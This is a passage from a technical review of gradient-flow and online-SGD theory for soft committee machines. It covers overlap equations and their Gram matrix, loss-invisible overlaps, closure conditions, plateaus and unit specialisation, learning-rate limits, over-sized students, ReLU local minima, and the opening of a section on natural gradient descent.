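Taking the inner product with $w^*_n$ and dividing by N gives the rate of change of R. For Q, both vectors move, so the product rule gives two terms of each kind:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -(AR+BT),\qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = -(AQ+QA+BR^{\mathsf T}+RB^{\mathsf T}).$$

Ger and Barak derive a similar equation for a recurrent network in which all the weight vectors learn. They collect all the overlaps in one matrix, also called Q, which changes at the rate −(MQ + QM)/N, where M is a symmetric matrix of loss derivatives. Their Q is also a Gram matrix, because its entries are inner products of weight vectors, but it is not the same matrix as G. With three student and three teacher units, the matrix of overlaps is 6 × 6 and G is 15 × 15.

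### Why the online equations agree at small learning rates

The loss on one example is ℓ = ½Δ², and its derivative with respect to the field $\lambda_i$ is $g'(\lambda_i)\Delta$. The online equation for R from the previous section is therefore $dR_{in}/d\alpha=-\eta\,\langle(\partial\ell/\partial\lambda_i)\,\rho_n\rangle$. Integration by parts for Gaussian variables replaces the factor $\rho_n$ with derivatives:

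$$\Big\langle\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\lambda_i}\,\rho_n\Big\rangle=\sum_k\Big\langle\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial\lambda_i\,\partial\lambda_k}\Big\rangle R_{kn}+\sum_m\Big\langle\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial\lambda_i\,\partial\rho_m}\Big\rangle T_{mn}.$$

The averages on the right are the entries of A and B, by a standard property of Gaussian averages. Differentiating ⟨ℓ⟩ with respect to the covariance of two different fields gives the average second derivative of ℓ in those fields. Differentiating with respect to a variance gives half the average second derivative in that field, hence the factor 2 in $A_{ii}$. So the online equation for R is $dR/d\alpha=-\eta(AR+BT)$, and the two terms in dQ/dα that are linear in η give the matrix equation for Q in the same way.

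Only the η² term is left over, and in the time variable t = ηα it disappears as the learning rate goes to zero.

We can check this with a single erf unit. At R = 0 and Q = T = 1, the arcsine formula gives ∂L/∂R = −1/π, and the first row of G is (1, 0). R therefore grows at the rate 1/π in t, or η/π in α, which matches the three-field average. Under gradient flow, we can obtain A and B by differentiating arcsines instead of computing three-field averages.

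### One linear unit and direct descent on the overlaps

For the single linear unit of the previous section, the loss L = ½(Q + 1 − 2R) has derivatives −1 and ½ with respect to R and Q everywhere. With the overlaps in the order (R, Q),

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&2R\\2R&4Q\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det G=4(Q-R^2),$$

and multiplying out gives the earlier equations without their η² term, dR/dt = 1 − R and dQ/dt = 2(R − Q).

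Starting from R = 0 and Q = 1, the student's weight vector moves in a straight line towards the teacher's. The solution is $R=1-e^{-t}$, $Q=1-2e^{-t}+2e^{-2t}$ and $L=e^{-2t}$. The student's vector first shortens, with Q falling to ½ at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and then returns to its initial length as it aligns with the teacher's.

If we instead treat R and Q as ordinary variables and descend the loss directly, without G, they change at constant rates because the gradient is constant. This gives R = t and Q = 1 − t/2.

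| t | R (weights) | Q (weights) | L (weights) | R (direct) | Q (direct) | L (direct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

The last entry is impossible, since an average of squares cannot be negative. Direct descent has moved to values of R and Q that no pair of weight vectors can have. Since R/√Q is the cosine of an angle and cannot exceed 1, Q must be at least R². Direct descent crosses this limit at t ≈ 0.78, when the student is parallel to the teacher and 78% as long. More generally, *A geometric study of many body systems* states that a matrix can hold the inner products of a set of vectors exactly when it is positive semidefinite and its rank is no greater than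 the dimension of the space. For teacher and student networks, the matrix containing Q, R and T must therefore stay positive semidefinite.

Gradient flow on the weights cannot break this rule, because the overlaps are always computed from actual weight vectors. For one unit with any activation function, the equations give d(Q − R²)/dt = −2A(Q − R²), so Q − R² may shrink or grow but cannot change sign.

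Direct descent also depends on an arbitrary choice of variables. Replacing Q with the student's length √Q changes the path, and the new path reaches the forbidden region at t ≈ 0.57. The weights follow the same path whichever variables describe it, because G changes with them. Nobody trains a network this way, but Ger and Barak use direct descent as a comparison to show how much the geometry of the weights matters.

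### What the entries of G do

Each diagonal entry of G sets how fast an overlap responds to its own loss derivative. If the student starts with random weights and the teacher's vectors are orthogonal with length 1, G is nearly diagonal at first, with entries of 1 for each $R_{in}$, 2 for each $Q_{ik}$ and 4 for each $Q_{ii}$. So for loss derivatives of the same size, the squared length of a student vector changes four times as fast as its overlap with a teacher vector. The entries are larger for longer student vectors, so their lengths change faster still.

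The off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix let the loss derivative with respect to one overlap change another. In the one-unit example, the derivative with respect to R contributes 2R to dQ/dt, because a step towards the teacher lengthens a student that is partly aligned with it. The derivative with respect to Q contributes −R to dR/dt, because shortening the student also reduces its overlap with the teacher. Both contributions are zero at R = 0 and grow in size as the student aligns with the teacher.

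G changes only the timing when $G\nabla_\sigma L$ is a positive multiple of $\nabla_\sigma L$ throughout training. The overlaps then follow the path of direct descent at a different speed. This happens if G is a multiple of the identity matrix, which is not true of a soft committee machine with the 1, 2, 4 pattern even at the start. G is close to a multiple of the identity in Ger and Barak's linear recurrent network when the four trained vectors start out random and equally long. In their comparison, that start changed only the timing, a start with two correlated vectors changed the path, and a start with one vector much longer than another changed the solution as well. The solution could change because their task fixes only the product of two of the overlaps, so a whole curve of overlap values solves it.

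When G is singular, some combination of overlaps cannot change to first order, however the weights move. In the one-unit case this happens at Q = R², where the student is parallel to the teacher. Any small change in direction then alters the angle's cosine only to second order, so Q − R² has zero gradient with respect to the weights. Talamini gives the general rule that the rank of G equals the dimension of the part of the region in which the overlaps lie. The rank is 2 in the interior, where Q > R² and the overlaps can vary independently, and 1 on the boundary curve. Outside the region, the formula for G yields a matrix that is not positive semidefinite. For example, its determinant is −2 at the last point that direct descent reaches in the table.

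With several units, and assuming the teacher's vectors are linearly independent, G is singular when some combination of the student's vectors lies in the span of the teacher's vectors. For example, this happens when two student units are identical, because their difference is zero, and gradient flow then cannot separate them.

A singular G also stops training in the linear example. The loss derivatives with respect to R and Q are −1 and ½ everywhere, including at the solution R = Q = 1, so the loss would have no minimum if R and Q could vary freely. The overlaps stop at the solution because G maps this non-zero gradient to zero.

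### Preconditioning by accident and by design

In optimisation, a preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient, usually chosen to speed up convergence. Newton's method uses the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. G also multiplies the gradient in the equation for the overlaps, but it arises automatically whenever we run plain gradient descent on the weights and describe the result in terms of overlaps.

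Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, found the same kind of unplanned preconditioning in deep linear networks. Such a network multiplies its input by several weight matrices, so it can compute only what a single matrix can, but gradient descent on the separate factors moves their product differently from gradient descent on a single matrix. If the factors start out suitably balanced, the product W moves as though powers of $WW^{\mathsf T}$ and $W^{\mathsf T}W$ multiplied its gradient, which favours directions in which W is already large. In linear regression with a loss that raises the errors to a power above 2, extra layers sped up training, and in some experiments plain gradient descent with extra layers beat the adaptive methods AdaGrad and AdaDelta.

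Deliberately preconditioning with the inverse of G would cancel G and leave $d\sigma/dt=-\nabla_\sigma L$, which is direct descent. In the linear example this works only up to t ≈ 0.78, because the inverse of G contains the factor 1/(Q − R²) and the required weight speed grows without bound as Q approaches R². Natural gradient descent, covered in its own section below, uses the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which measures how the network's output distribution changes with the weights, so it does not simply cancel G.

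Ger and Barak call G a metric, but in standard geometric terms the metric is the inverse of G, because $d\sigma/dt=-G\nabla_\sigma L$ is steepest descent when $G^{-1}$ measures distances. Under this metric, the squared length of a small change in the overlaps is the smallest squared change in the weights that can produce it.

### Comparison with the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel is another Jacobian times its transpose. Its rows belong to the network's outputs on particular inputs, whereas the rows of D belong to overlaps. For a soft committee machine, the kernel for two inputs x and x′ is, up to a constant factor,

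$$\frac{x\cdot x'}{N}\sum_i g'(\lambda_i)\,g'(\lambda_i'),$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_i'$ are the fields that the two inputs produce in unit i. On a training set of 10,000 examples, this is a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix, compared with 15 × 15 for G with three units in each network.

Theorists use the kernel mostly for very wide networks, where it hardly changes during training and learning becomes almost linear. G can change even when the kernel is constant. For a single linear unit, g′ = 1 and the kernel is exactly constant, yet G goes from a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4 to a singular one. The output is linear in the weights, but Q is quadratic, so the gradient of Q changes as the weights move. Ger and Barak add that work on the kernel typically concentrates on the outputs, whereas their equations also follow quantities that do not affect the output.

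### Loss-visible and loss-invisible overlaps

Ger and Barak call overlaps loss-visible if the loss depends on them and loss-invisible if it does not. Loss-invisible overlaps still affect how learning proceeds. In a soft committee machine with erf units, the arcsine formula contains every entry of R and Q, so they are all loss-visible.

A linear committee is different. Its output is the sum of the fields, so the loss depends only on the sum of all entries of R and the sum of all entries of Q (the sum for T is constant):

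$$L=\tfrac12\Big(\sum_{i,k}Q_{ik}-2\sum_{i,n}R_{in}+\sum_{n,m}T_{nm}\Big).$$

With three units in each network, the 15 changing overlaps affect the loss only through two sums. The other 13 combinations of overlaps describe how the student divides these sums among its units.

These 13 combinations do not affect future values of the loss either. Every student vector moves at the same velocity, the sum of the teacher's vectors minus the sum of the student's, so the differences between the student's vectors never change. The student's sum therefore approaches the teacher's at the rate K, and the loss falls as $e^{-2Kt}$, however that sum is divided among the student's vectors. The invisible combinations record these initial differences, and the two visible sums obey closed equations.

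Things change when training also adjusts the output weights. The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with weights u and v, so that the output is z = uv times the input. The loss depends only on z. Since ∂z/∂u = v and ∂z/∂v = u, the one-entry Gram matrix for z is u² + v², and

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=-(u^2+v^2)\,\frac{dL}{dz}.$$

A network with u = v = 1 and a network with u = 10 and v = 0.1 both have z = 1 and give the same output for every input. When training starts, z moves about 50 times as fast in the second network, because u² + v² is about 100 there and 2 in the first. Here u² and v² fully meet the definition of loss-invisible.

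Ger and Barak's linear recurrent network has four visible overlaps and six invisible ones, which include the squared lengths of all four trained vectors. Changing the activation function to erf makes three of the six visible but leaves the full Gram matrix for all ten overlaps unchanged.

Invisible quantities also matter when fine-tuning large language models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, and many pairs of factors give the same product. In *Balanced LoRA*, Castin, Nadjahi and colleagues (2026) show that these pairs differ considerably in their condition numbers, which measure how unevenly gradient descent progresses across directions. They add a step that moves the factors to a balanced pair, after which training converged faster than with standard LoRA and gave better results on a range of tasks. Because the step leaves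 the product unchanged, any gain must come from how the factors move afterwards.

### When fewer variables suffice

*Characterization of Exact Lumpability for Vector Fields on Smooth Manifolds* (Horstmeyer and Atay, 2016) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a given flow on many variables to induce a closed flow on fewer. Any two states with the same reduced variables must give those variables the same velocity. R and Q satisfy this condition because G and the loss gradient depend only on overlaps, but the product z = uv does not, since z changes at different rates in the two networks with z = 1.

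That condition covers all starting points together. For a fixed starting point, z can still obey a closed equation, because gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant. If we call this constant c, then $u^2+v^2=\sqrt{c^2+4z^2}$, and the velocity becomes a function of z alone, with c determined by the starting point.

Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, develop this idea for networks in general. They ask when the Gram matrix of the reduced variables depends only on those variables and the initial weights, for every smooth loss. Their approach uses conserved quantities such as u² − v². The reduced variables and conserved quantities together determine the Gram matrix only if it stays constant along every direction in weight space that leaves them all fixed. If no such direction exists, the reduced variables and the starting point determine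 the weights themselves, at least locally.

For ReLU networks of any depth, Marcotte and colleagues prove that this happens at almost any starting point when the reduced variables are products of weights along the paths from input to output. However, an ordinary layered network has only one independent conserved quantity per hidden unit, so the number of degrees of freedom falls only by the number of hidden units. The overlaps of a narrow committee machine replace millions of weights with a handful of variables, but only after averaging over inputs.

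Closed equations are harder to obtain for linear networks. Let the network's overall matrix be $Z=UV^{\mathsf T}$, where U and V each have one column per hidden unit. Z follows a closed equation if $U^{\mathsf T}U-V^{\mathsf T}V$ is a multiple of the identity at the start, a condition that Marcotte and colleagues call relaxed balance. They also show that, when U and V have full rank and there are no more hidden units than the larger of the input and output dimensions, a slightly stronger form of closure fails at every other starting point. An exception is the inner product z = u·v of two trained vectors, which follows a closed equation from any start, although its Gram matrix $|u|^2+|v|^2$ contains two squared lengths that z alone does not determine.

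They left wider networks open, and Tao (2026), in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, settles that case when U and V each have full row rank. Z then follows a closed equation only from two special families of starting points. Initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, such as the normal, have zero probability of being in either family, except when the input and output are both single numbers. Tao's result concerns exact closure for every smooth loss, so it does not rule out approximate descriptions or simplifications that work with one particular loss.

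Whether a set of reduced variables has a closed description can depend on which losses we test. Tao's example has three weights (x, y, z) and two reduced variables, x and y + x²z. The weights (½, 0, 0) and (½, −1/20, 1/5) give the same reduced variables, but the off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is 0 for the first and 1/5 for the second. If we test only losses linear in the reduced variables, a closed description exists near any fixed starting point. In the same example, Tao finds a family of quadratic losses, all with the same curvature, for which no closed description exists even when training always starts from zero. Agreement on one loss is therefore weak evidence that a set of variables is complete. R and Q avoid this problem because the entries of G are overlaps whatever the loss.

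If the chosen variables do not form a closed system, one can add the missing ones. Ger and Barak follow ten overlaps, although the loss of their linear network depends on only four. For two-layer linear networks, Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, follow the full covariance matrix of the incoming and outgoing weights, averaged over hidden units. Its size depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs, not the number of hidden units, and its equation has the same form as Ger and Barak's −(MQ + QM)/N. The loss depends only on the block that pairs incoming with outgoing weights. The other two blocks, which are loss-invisible, set the speed at which the network's overall matrix changes.

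Zhang and Peyré prove a minimum rate at which the loss falls by tracking the invisible blocks. If all weights start uncorrelated with variance σ², conservation laws keep each invisible block from becoming smaller than σ² in any direction. For a squared loss on uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, the loss then decreases at least as fast as $e^{-4\sigma^2t}$. Without such a lower bound on the blocks, training can stall. In one example with two inputs and two outputs, the hidden units initially have no weight on the second input or the second output, and the target connects exactly those two. The gradient with respect to the overall matrix is not zero, but multiplying it by the invisible blocks gives zero, so the weights don't change.

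All of these results assume gradient flow. With a finite learning rate, a closed description must also account for the fluctuations of SGD. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (2022) therefore uses a condition called asymptotic closability, which *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) also adopts. It requires that, as the dimension goes to infinity, both the average motion of the reduced variables and the size of their random fluctuations depend only on those variables. At finite dimension, they may also depend on the other weights, provided that this dependence vanishes in the limit.

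## What the equations predict: plateaus, specialisation and final error

Soft committee machines learn in stages. Saad and Solla solved their equations for three student units and three teacher units at η = 0.1. The error fell quickly, stayed almost constant for a long stretch called the plateau, and then decayed to zero. On the plateau, every student unit had about the same overlap with every teacher unit. The student units then specialised, each aligning with one teacher unit. Goldt and colleagues saw the same sequence in single runs of SGD with N = 784 and four teacher units.

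We can calculate most of this by hand for erf units. The teacher's vectors are orthogonal in what follows, with $T_{nn}=1$.

### The symmetric fixed point

On the plateau the overlaps have hardly any structure, so suppose that they have none: every $R_{in}$ equals R, and every entry of Q, on or off the diagonal, equals one number Q. With K = M and the η² term dropped, the three-field averages give

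$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha}=\frac{2\eta}{\pi(1+Q)}\left[\frac{1+Q-KR^2}{\sqrt{2(1+Q)-R^2}}-\frac{KR}{\sqrt{1+2Q}}\right],$$

$$\frac{dQ}{d\alpha}=\frac{4\eta}{\pi(1+Q)}\left[\frac{KR}{\sqrt{2(1+Q)-R^2}}-\frac{KQ}{\sqrt{1+2Q}}\right].$$

*Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (Richert, Worschech and Rosenow, 2021) uses the same pair of equations but rescales the outputs, which multiplies both rates by 1/K.

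At a fixed point both brackets are zero. Eliminating the square roots between them leaves Q = KR². Putting this back into either bracket and squaring gives (2K − 1)Q² + (2K − 2)Q − 1 = 0, which factorises as [(2K − 1)Q − 1](Q + 1) = 0. Writing C for the overlap between two different student units, we get

$$Q^*=C^*=\frac{1}{2K-1},\qquad R^*=\frac{1}{\sqrt{K(2K-1)}} .$$

Since Q* = C*, all the student's weight vectors are identical, and each is R* times the sum of the teacher's vectors. The arguments of the arcsines in the error formula also simplify. Both the student-student and the student-teacher terms become arcsin(1/2K), so

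$$\epsilon_g^*=\frac{K}{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{6}-K\arcsin\frac{1}{2K}\right].$$

For K = 3 this gives Q* = 0.2, R* ≈ 0.258 and an error of 0.0203.

A student whose weights are all zero has an error of K/6, or 0.5 for three units, so a student on the plateau, with an error of 0.0203, has already removed 96% of it. It has learned roughly the linear part of the teacher. The best linear approximation to a single erf unit leaves an error of ½(1/3 − 1/π) ≈ 0.0075, or 0.0225 for three units, which is slightly more than the plateau error. As K grows, the plateau error per teacher unit approaches ½(1/3 − 1/π), and Richert and colleagues obtain the same limit.

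### Why identical hidden units cause a plateau

The linear part of the teacher depends only on the sum of its weight vectors, so a student can match it without its units specialising to individual teacher units. All student units receive nearly the same gradient towards that sum, and they reach it quickly.

For the student to improve further, its units must become different from one another, but the loss does not determine which student unit should match which teacher unit, because exchanging two hidden units leaves a committee's output unchanged. With three units in each network, there are six equally good pairings, and the symmetric fixed point favours none of them. Gradient flow cannot separate identical units, so specialisation can only start from the small differences left by the random initialisation, and the gradient that enlarges a difference is proportional to the difference itself.

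The fixed point is therefore a saddle and not a local minimum. To find the growth rate, add a small amount $r_{in}$ to each $R_{in}$, choosing the amounts so that every row and every column of r sums to zero. To first order this leaves Q, C and the error unchanged. In the linearised equation for R, two terms cancel because dQ/dα = 0 at the fixed point, and what remains is

$$\frac{dr_{in}}{d\alpha}=\frac{2\eta}{\pi}\,\frac{R^*}{\big[2(1+Q^*)-R^{*2}\big]^{3/2}}\;r_{in}.$$

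The square bracket equals (2K + 1)/K, so every such perturbation grows as $e^{\eta\alpha/\tau}$ with

$$\tau=\frac{\pi}{2K}\,(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2}\;\approx\;2\pi K\ \text{ for large } K.$$

Saad and Solla describe the unstable direction as one in which each student unit gains an overlap r with its own teacher unit and loses r/(K − 1) with each of the other teacher units.

For K = 3, τ is 21.7, about 15% above the large-K value of 18.8. The error falls only with the square of the perturbation r, by about 0.10r². When the growing overlap has risen from 0.26 to 0.31, the error has dropped by only about 1%, so specialisation is well under way before it is visible in the learning curve.

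### How long the plateau lasts

A perturbation that starts at size $r_0$ becomes comparable to R* after a learning time of about (τ/η) ln(R*/$r_0$). Saad and Solla drew the initial overlaps from the range 0 to 10⁻¹². With K = 3 and η = 0.1, τ/η is 217 and the logarithm is about 26, so the plateau should last for α ≈ 5,700. This estimate is rough because the first fast phase of training also changes the asymmetry. However, it depends only logarithmically on $r_0$, so an error of a factor of 10 in $r_0$ shifts it by only 500.

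An initial overlap of 10⁻¹² is far smaller than any real network would have, since initial overlaps are typically about 1/√N, which equals 10⁻¹² only if N = 10²⁴.

| Initial asymmetry | N for which 1/√N has this size | Estimated plateau length (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁴ | 700 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁶ | 1,200 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10¹² | 2,700 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10²⁴ | 5,700 |

The plateau still lasts for many examples at realistic sizes. For N = 10,000, a learning time of 700 means seven million examples, during which the error barely changes. The number of examples grows as N ln N.

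The calculation proves that a long plateau can occur without a local minimum, noisy labels or a shortage of data. A plateau in another network's training curve may have a different cause, and the loss curve alone is not enough to identify it. To show that the cause is the same, one would need to find differences between hidden units that grow exponentially while the loss stays flat.

A plateau in this literature can also be a range of data sizes rather than a stretch of training time. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) treats ReLU committees as a physical system in thermal equilibrium. Below a critical amount of training data, the units stay unspecialised and the error is constant at 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09, however long training continues. Above that amount, specialisation increases continuously from zero.

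### The effect of the learning rate

In the small-η theory, plateau length is inversely proportional to the learning rate η. Saad and Solla solved the full equations at several learning rates and found quantitative agreement with this prediction.

It also makes the plateau higher. At finite η, each student vector keeps a component at right angles to all the teacher's vectors, and these components differ from unit to unit. They leave C at C* but raise the squared lengths to Q* + q, which adds

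$$\frac{K}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{2K-1}{2K+1}}\;q$$

to the error. For K = 3 this is 0.81q, so an excess of 0.01 raises the plateau by 40%. In Saad and Solla's numerical solutions, q increases with η. (One sentence in their paper has the plateau rising as η decreases, which contradicts their formula.)

The learning rate cannot be raised indefinitely, because the student must also converge once it has specialised. Saad and Solla linearised the full equations, including the η² term, around the perfect solution. One mode of decay turns into growth above

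$$\eta_{\max}\approx\frac{\sqrt3\,\pi}{K}.$$

The overshoot argument for the linear unit gives the same value. Here an update changes the student's output on the current example by about $-\eta\Delta\sum_i g'(\lambda_i)^2$. Near the solution each term averages 2/(π√3) ≈ 0.37, so for large K the limit is reached when 0.37Kη = 2, or η = √3π/K. All K units respond to the same error, so each unit's step must be smaller when there are more units.

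Goldt and colleagues give a fuller expression, √3π/(K + 3/√5 − 1). For three units it gives 1.63, compared with 1.81 from the leading-order formula. For one unit it gives the 4.06 quoted earlier.

### Specialisation in unequal teachers and undersized students

If the teacher's vectors all have the same length, the student units specialise at the same time. If the lengths differ, Saad and Solla found that the student leaves the symmetric state in several steps, in order of the teacher units' importance. Natural gradient descent shortens plateaus in a different way, which the next section covers.

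When the student has fewer units than the teacher, the early stages look similar, but the error levels off above zero. Each student unit specialises on one teacher unit while keeping an overlap of about 1/K with every teacher unit that no student unit has specialised on. For large K, Saad and Solla's approximate formula gives a final error of about 0.0075(M − K). This error again comes from the nonlinear part of the erf units, because the student units together reproduce only the linear part of the missing units. With a fixed learning rate η, the error stays somewhat above this value, and η has to shrink during training for the error to reach it. Of the power-law schedules that Saad and Solla tried, the error fell fastest when η decreased as the inverse square root of the learning time.

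### Students larger than the teacher

A student with more units than the teacher, K > M, can still learn a noiseless teacher perfectly. In the standard committee, M units specialise and the weights of the surplus L = K − M units shrink to zero.

Label noise changes this. Goldt and colleagues expanded the equations around the perfect solution for noise of small variance σ². For erf units and small η, the final error is

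$$\epsilon_g^*=\frac{\sigma^2\eta}{2\pi}\left(L+\frac{M}{\sqrt3}\right).$$

A surplus unit has nothing to learn, but every noisy label still moves its weights. Near zero weight, noise adds 2η²σ²/π to dQ/dα for that unit, while the gradient removes 4ηQ/π. The two balance at Q = ησ²/2, where the unit contributes an error of Q/π = ησ²/(2π), which is the coefficient of L. A specialised unit contributes less by a factor of √3. With four teacher units, going from K = 4 to K = 8 therefore multiplies the final error by 2.7.

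Single SGD runs with N = 784, η = 0.05 and σ = 0.01 agreed closely with the full version of this result. Weight decay did not help in any setting that Goldt and colleagues tried. Setting η = 1/K only made the error level off at large L instead of growing without limit. The increase with L does not depend on specialisation. They calculated a similar increase for linear committees, whose units never specialise, and measured one in ReLU committees, whose units do not pair off one to one.

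### Why training both layers reverses the trend

When Goldt and colleagues trained the output weights too, instead of fixing them at 1, larger sigmoidal students ended with smaller errors. In one run, the teacher had two units, each with output weight v* = 4, and the student had five units. Two student units aligned with the first teacher unit and three with the second, and the output weights within each group summed to approximately v*.

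Goldt and colleagues call this the denoising solution, because the student's output resembles a weighted average of several estimates of each teacher unit. With one teacher unit and small η, the final error is

$$\epsilon_g^*=\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2 v^{*2}}{2\sqrt3\,\pi K},$$

which falls as 1/K where the committee's error rises with K.

The 1/K gain comes from smaller steps. If each of K identical units has output weight v*/K, its gradient is K times smaller than that of a single unit with weight v*. The group then behaves exactly like one unit trained at the learning rate η/K, and putting η/K into the one-unit formula reproduces the 1/K. It is therefore somewhat misleading to think of the "average" as combining K independent estimates whose errors cancel. Units that have aligned with the same teacher unit have almost the same field, so a noisy label moves them all by almost the same vector,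 and averaging cannot remove this shared error.

If this is right, training the second layer should be unnecessary, as Richert and colleagues found. They fixed the output weights but scaled the student's total output by √M/K and the teacher's by 1/√M. With two teacher units, σ² = 0.01 and η = 1, the final error fell roughly in proportion to 1/K as K went from 2 to 4 to 6. Goldt and colleagues also found that linear committees with fixed output weights of 1/K improve with size, and that they outperform linear students with both layers trained from small initial weights.

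Smaller steps also slow learning down. In Richert and colleagues' committees, the height of the plateau did not depend on K, but its length was proportional to K. Raising the learning rate in proportion to K made the curves coincide. Since η and K enter the error formula above only as η/K, the same adjustment would cancel the improvement in final error. Larger students therefore reach a lower final error here because their effective learning rate is smaller, and lowering η would have the same effect in a small student.

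The error also decays more slowly late in training when two student units learn the same teacher unit. One student unit can then move away from the teacher unit while the other moves the opposite way, without changing the output to first order. For K = 4 and M = 2 without noise, Richert and colleagues found two such soft directions. Deviations along them shrink only as $1/\sqrt\alpha$, so the error decays as $1/\alpha^2$ instead of exponentially.

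Training is not guaranteed to reach the averaging solution. Goldt and colleagues report that large students can spend a long time on plateaus where their units are unevenly divided among the teacher's units. In ReLU and linear networks, training both layers made the final error independent of K.

These results make it hard to draw a general lesson about the size of trained networks. With the same algorithm and the same kind of data, the error can rise, fall or stay constant as units are added, depending on the output weights and the activation function. Repeating examples can also change the trend. When Goldt and colleagues reused a small fixed training set, nonlinear students with K > M did best, even with their output weights fixed.

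### Quadratic units: extra units barely speed the escape

Extra units might still help a student leave the plateau. Bocchi and colleagues tested this for units that square their fields, with Gaussian inputs, a small learning rate and outputs averaged over the hidden units.

These networks have a different kind of plateau. A squared field has no linear part from which the student could learn the sum of the teacher vectors early on. The squared lengths of the student's vectors move quickly from 1 to K/(K + 2), and the student then stays on the plateau with almost no overlap with the teacher. Each $R_{in}$ grows exponentially from its small random starting value, at a rate of 8/(KM) in the time variable ηα. The student units do not affect one another until their overlaps have become large.

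To compare students of different sizes fairly, Bocchi and colleagues first looked for the best learning rate at each K. In numerical solutions with M = 3, it grew in proportion to K. With that scaling, the average relative reduction in the loss is

$$\frac{4\epsilon^2\,\big(e^{16t/M}-1\big)}{1+2/M-K/(K+2)},\qquad t=\frac{\eta\alpha}{K},$$

where ε is the typical size of the initial overlaps. The exponential contains M but not K. Extra units appear only in the denominator, where they make little difference. For M = 3 and ε = 0.01, the loss has fallen by 10% at t ≈ 1.05 if K = 3 and at t ≈ 1.02 if K = 6, and no student, however wide, gets there before t ≈ 0.96. More units give more chances of a lucky start, but each unit still has to find the teacher alone.

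For K = 6, M = 3 and η = 0.01, the average of ten simulations with N = 10,000 closely followed the numerical solution of the equations.

Specialisation in the usual sense does not occur in a quadratic network, because rotating the student vectors among themselves leaves the output unchanged. For M > 1, the perfect solutions therefore form a continuous family, and the student cannot identify individual teacher units. The absence of one-to-one alignment does not mean that the student has failed to learn. Bocchi and colleagues argue that training leads to the perfect solution nearest to the starting weights. Their derivation relies on an assumption about how Q evolves, which they support numerically.

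### ReLU units: extra units change where training ends

A saddle only delays learning, but ReLU students can also get stuck permanently at a local minimum. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* finds these minima by solving for the fixed points of the overlap equations, again with Gaussian inputs and orthogonal teacher vectors. The minima fall into families according to how many student units point away from the teacher unit they should match.

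The shape of the ReLU function makes such a mistake stable. A unit pointing the wrong way outputs ReLU(−ρ), which equals ReLU(ρ) − ρ, so its error is linear in the input. The other units can partly cancel this error by changing direction slightly, after which the gradient no longer turns the misdirected unit around.

The paper follows gradient flow from 10,000 random starts for 17 teacher units. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in each family.

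| Student units K | None reversed (zero error) | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13.1 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 18.9 | 7.6 |
| 18 | 59.3 | 0 | 2.1 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| 19 | 99.6 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0 |

One extra unit raises the success rate from 13% to about 60% and eliminates the family with one reversed unit, but families with two or more remain. The effect of the second extra unit is less certain, because another table in the same paper, also for plain gradient descent, lists success rates of 64% for K = 18 and 77.5% for K = 19. When both layers were trained, 99.5% of runs with K = 19 succeeded.

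The calculation takes N to be infinite, but the minima are not an artefact of that limit. When the initial overlaps were computed from random weights with N = 784, 392 and 196, the final losses still clustered around the predicted values, with more spread at smaller N.

A few runs with erf units, K = M = 12 and fixed-length student vectors produced no reversed units. This makes sense because reversing an erf unit flips the sign of its whole output, including the nonlinear part, which the other units cannot easily supply. An erf student that seems stuck may therefore only need more training time, whereas most ReLU students with K = M = 17 never reach zero error.

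## Natural gradient compared with plain gradient descent

Plain gradient descent is slow to leave a plateau because only a weak gradient separates similar student units. Natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari proposed in 1998, enlarges such weak gradients. It measures a step by the change in the network's outputs rather than in its weights, so it takes longer steps in directions that hardly affect the outputs.

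### The Fisher information matrix

Amari's method needs a network whose outputs follow a probability distribution. For a soft committee machine, we can get one by adding Gaussian noise to the output. A small change dθ in the weights then changes the distribution slightly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is $\tfrac12\,d\theta^{\mathsf T}F\,d\theta$ to leading order, where F is the Fisher information matrix. F has one N × N block for each pair of student units. Up to a constant factor, the block is

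$$F_{ij}=\langle g'(\lambda_i)\,g'(\lambda_j)\,x\,x^{\mathsf T}\rangle .$$

Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of F:

$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i-\frac{\eta}{\sqrt N}\sum_j (F^{-1})_{ij}\,g'(\lambda_j)\,\Delta\,x .$$

The variance of the added noise cancels, so the algorithm does not need to know it.

Amari, Ozeki and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics of Learning in MLP*, give the matrix and its inverse for a single erf unit with standard Gaussian inputs. In the notation used here,

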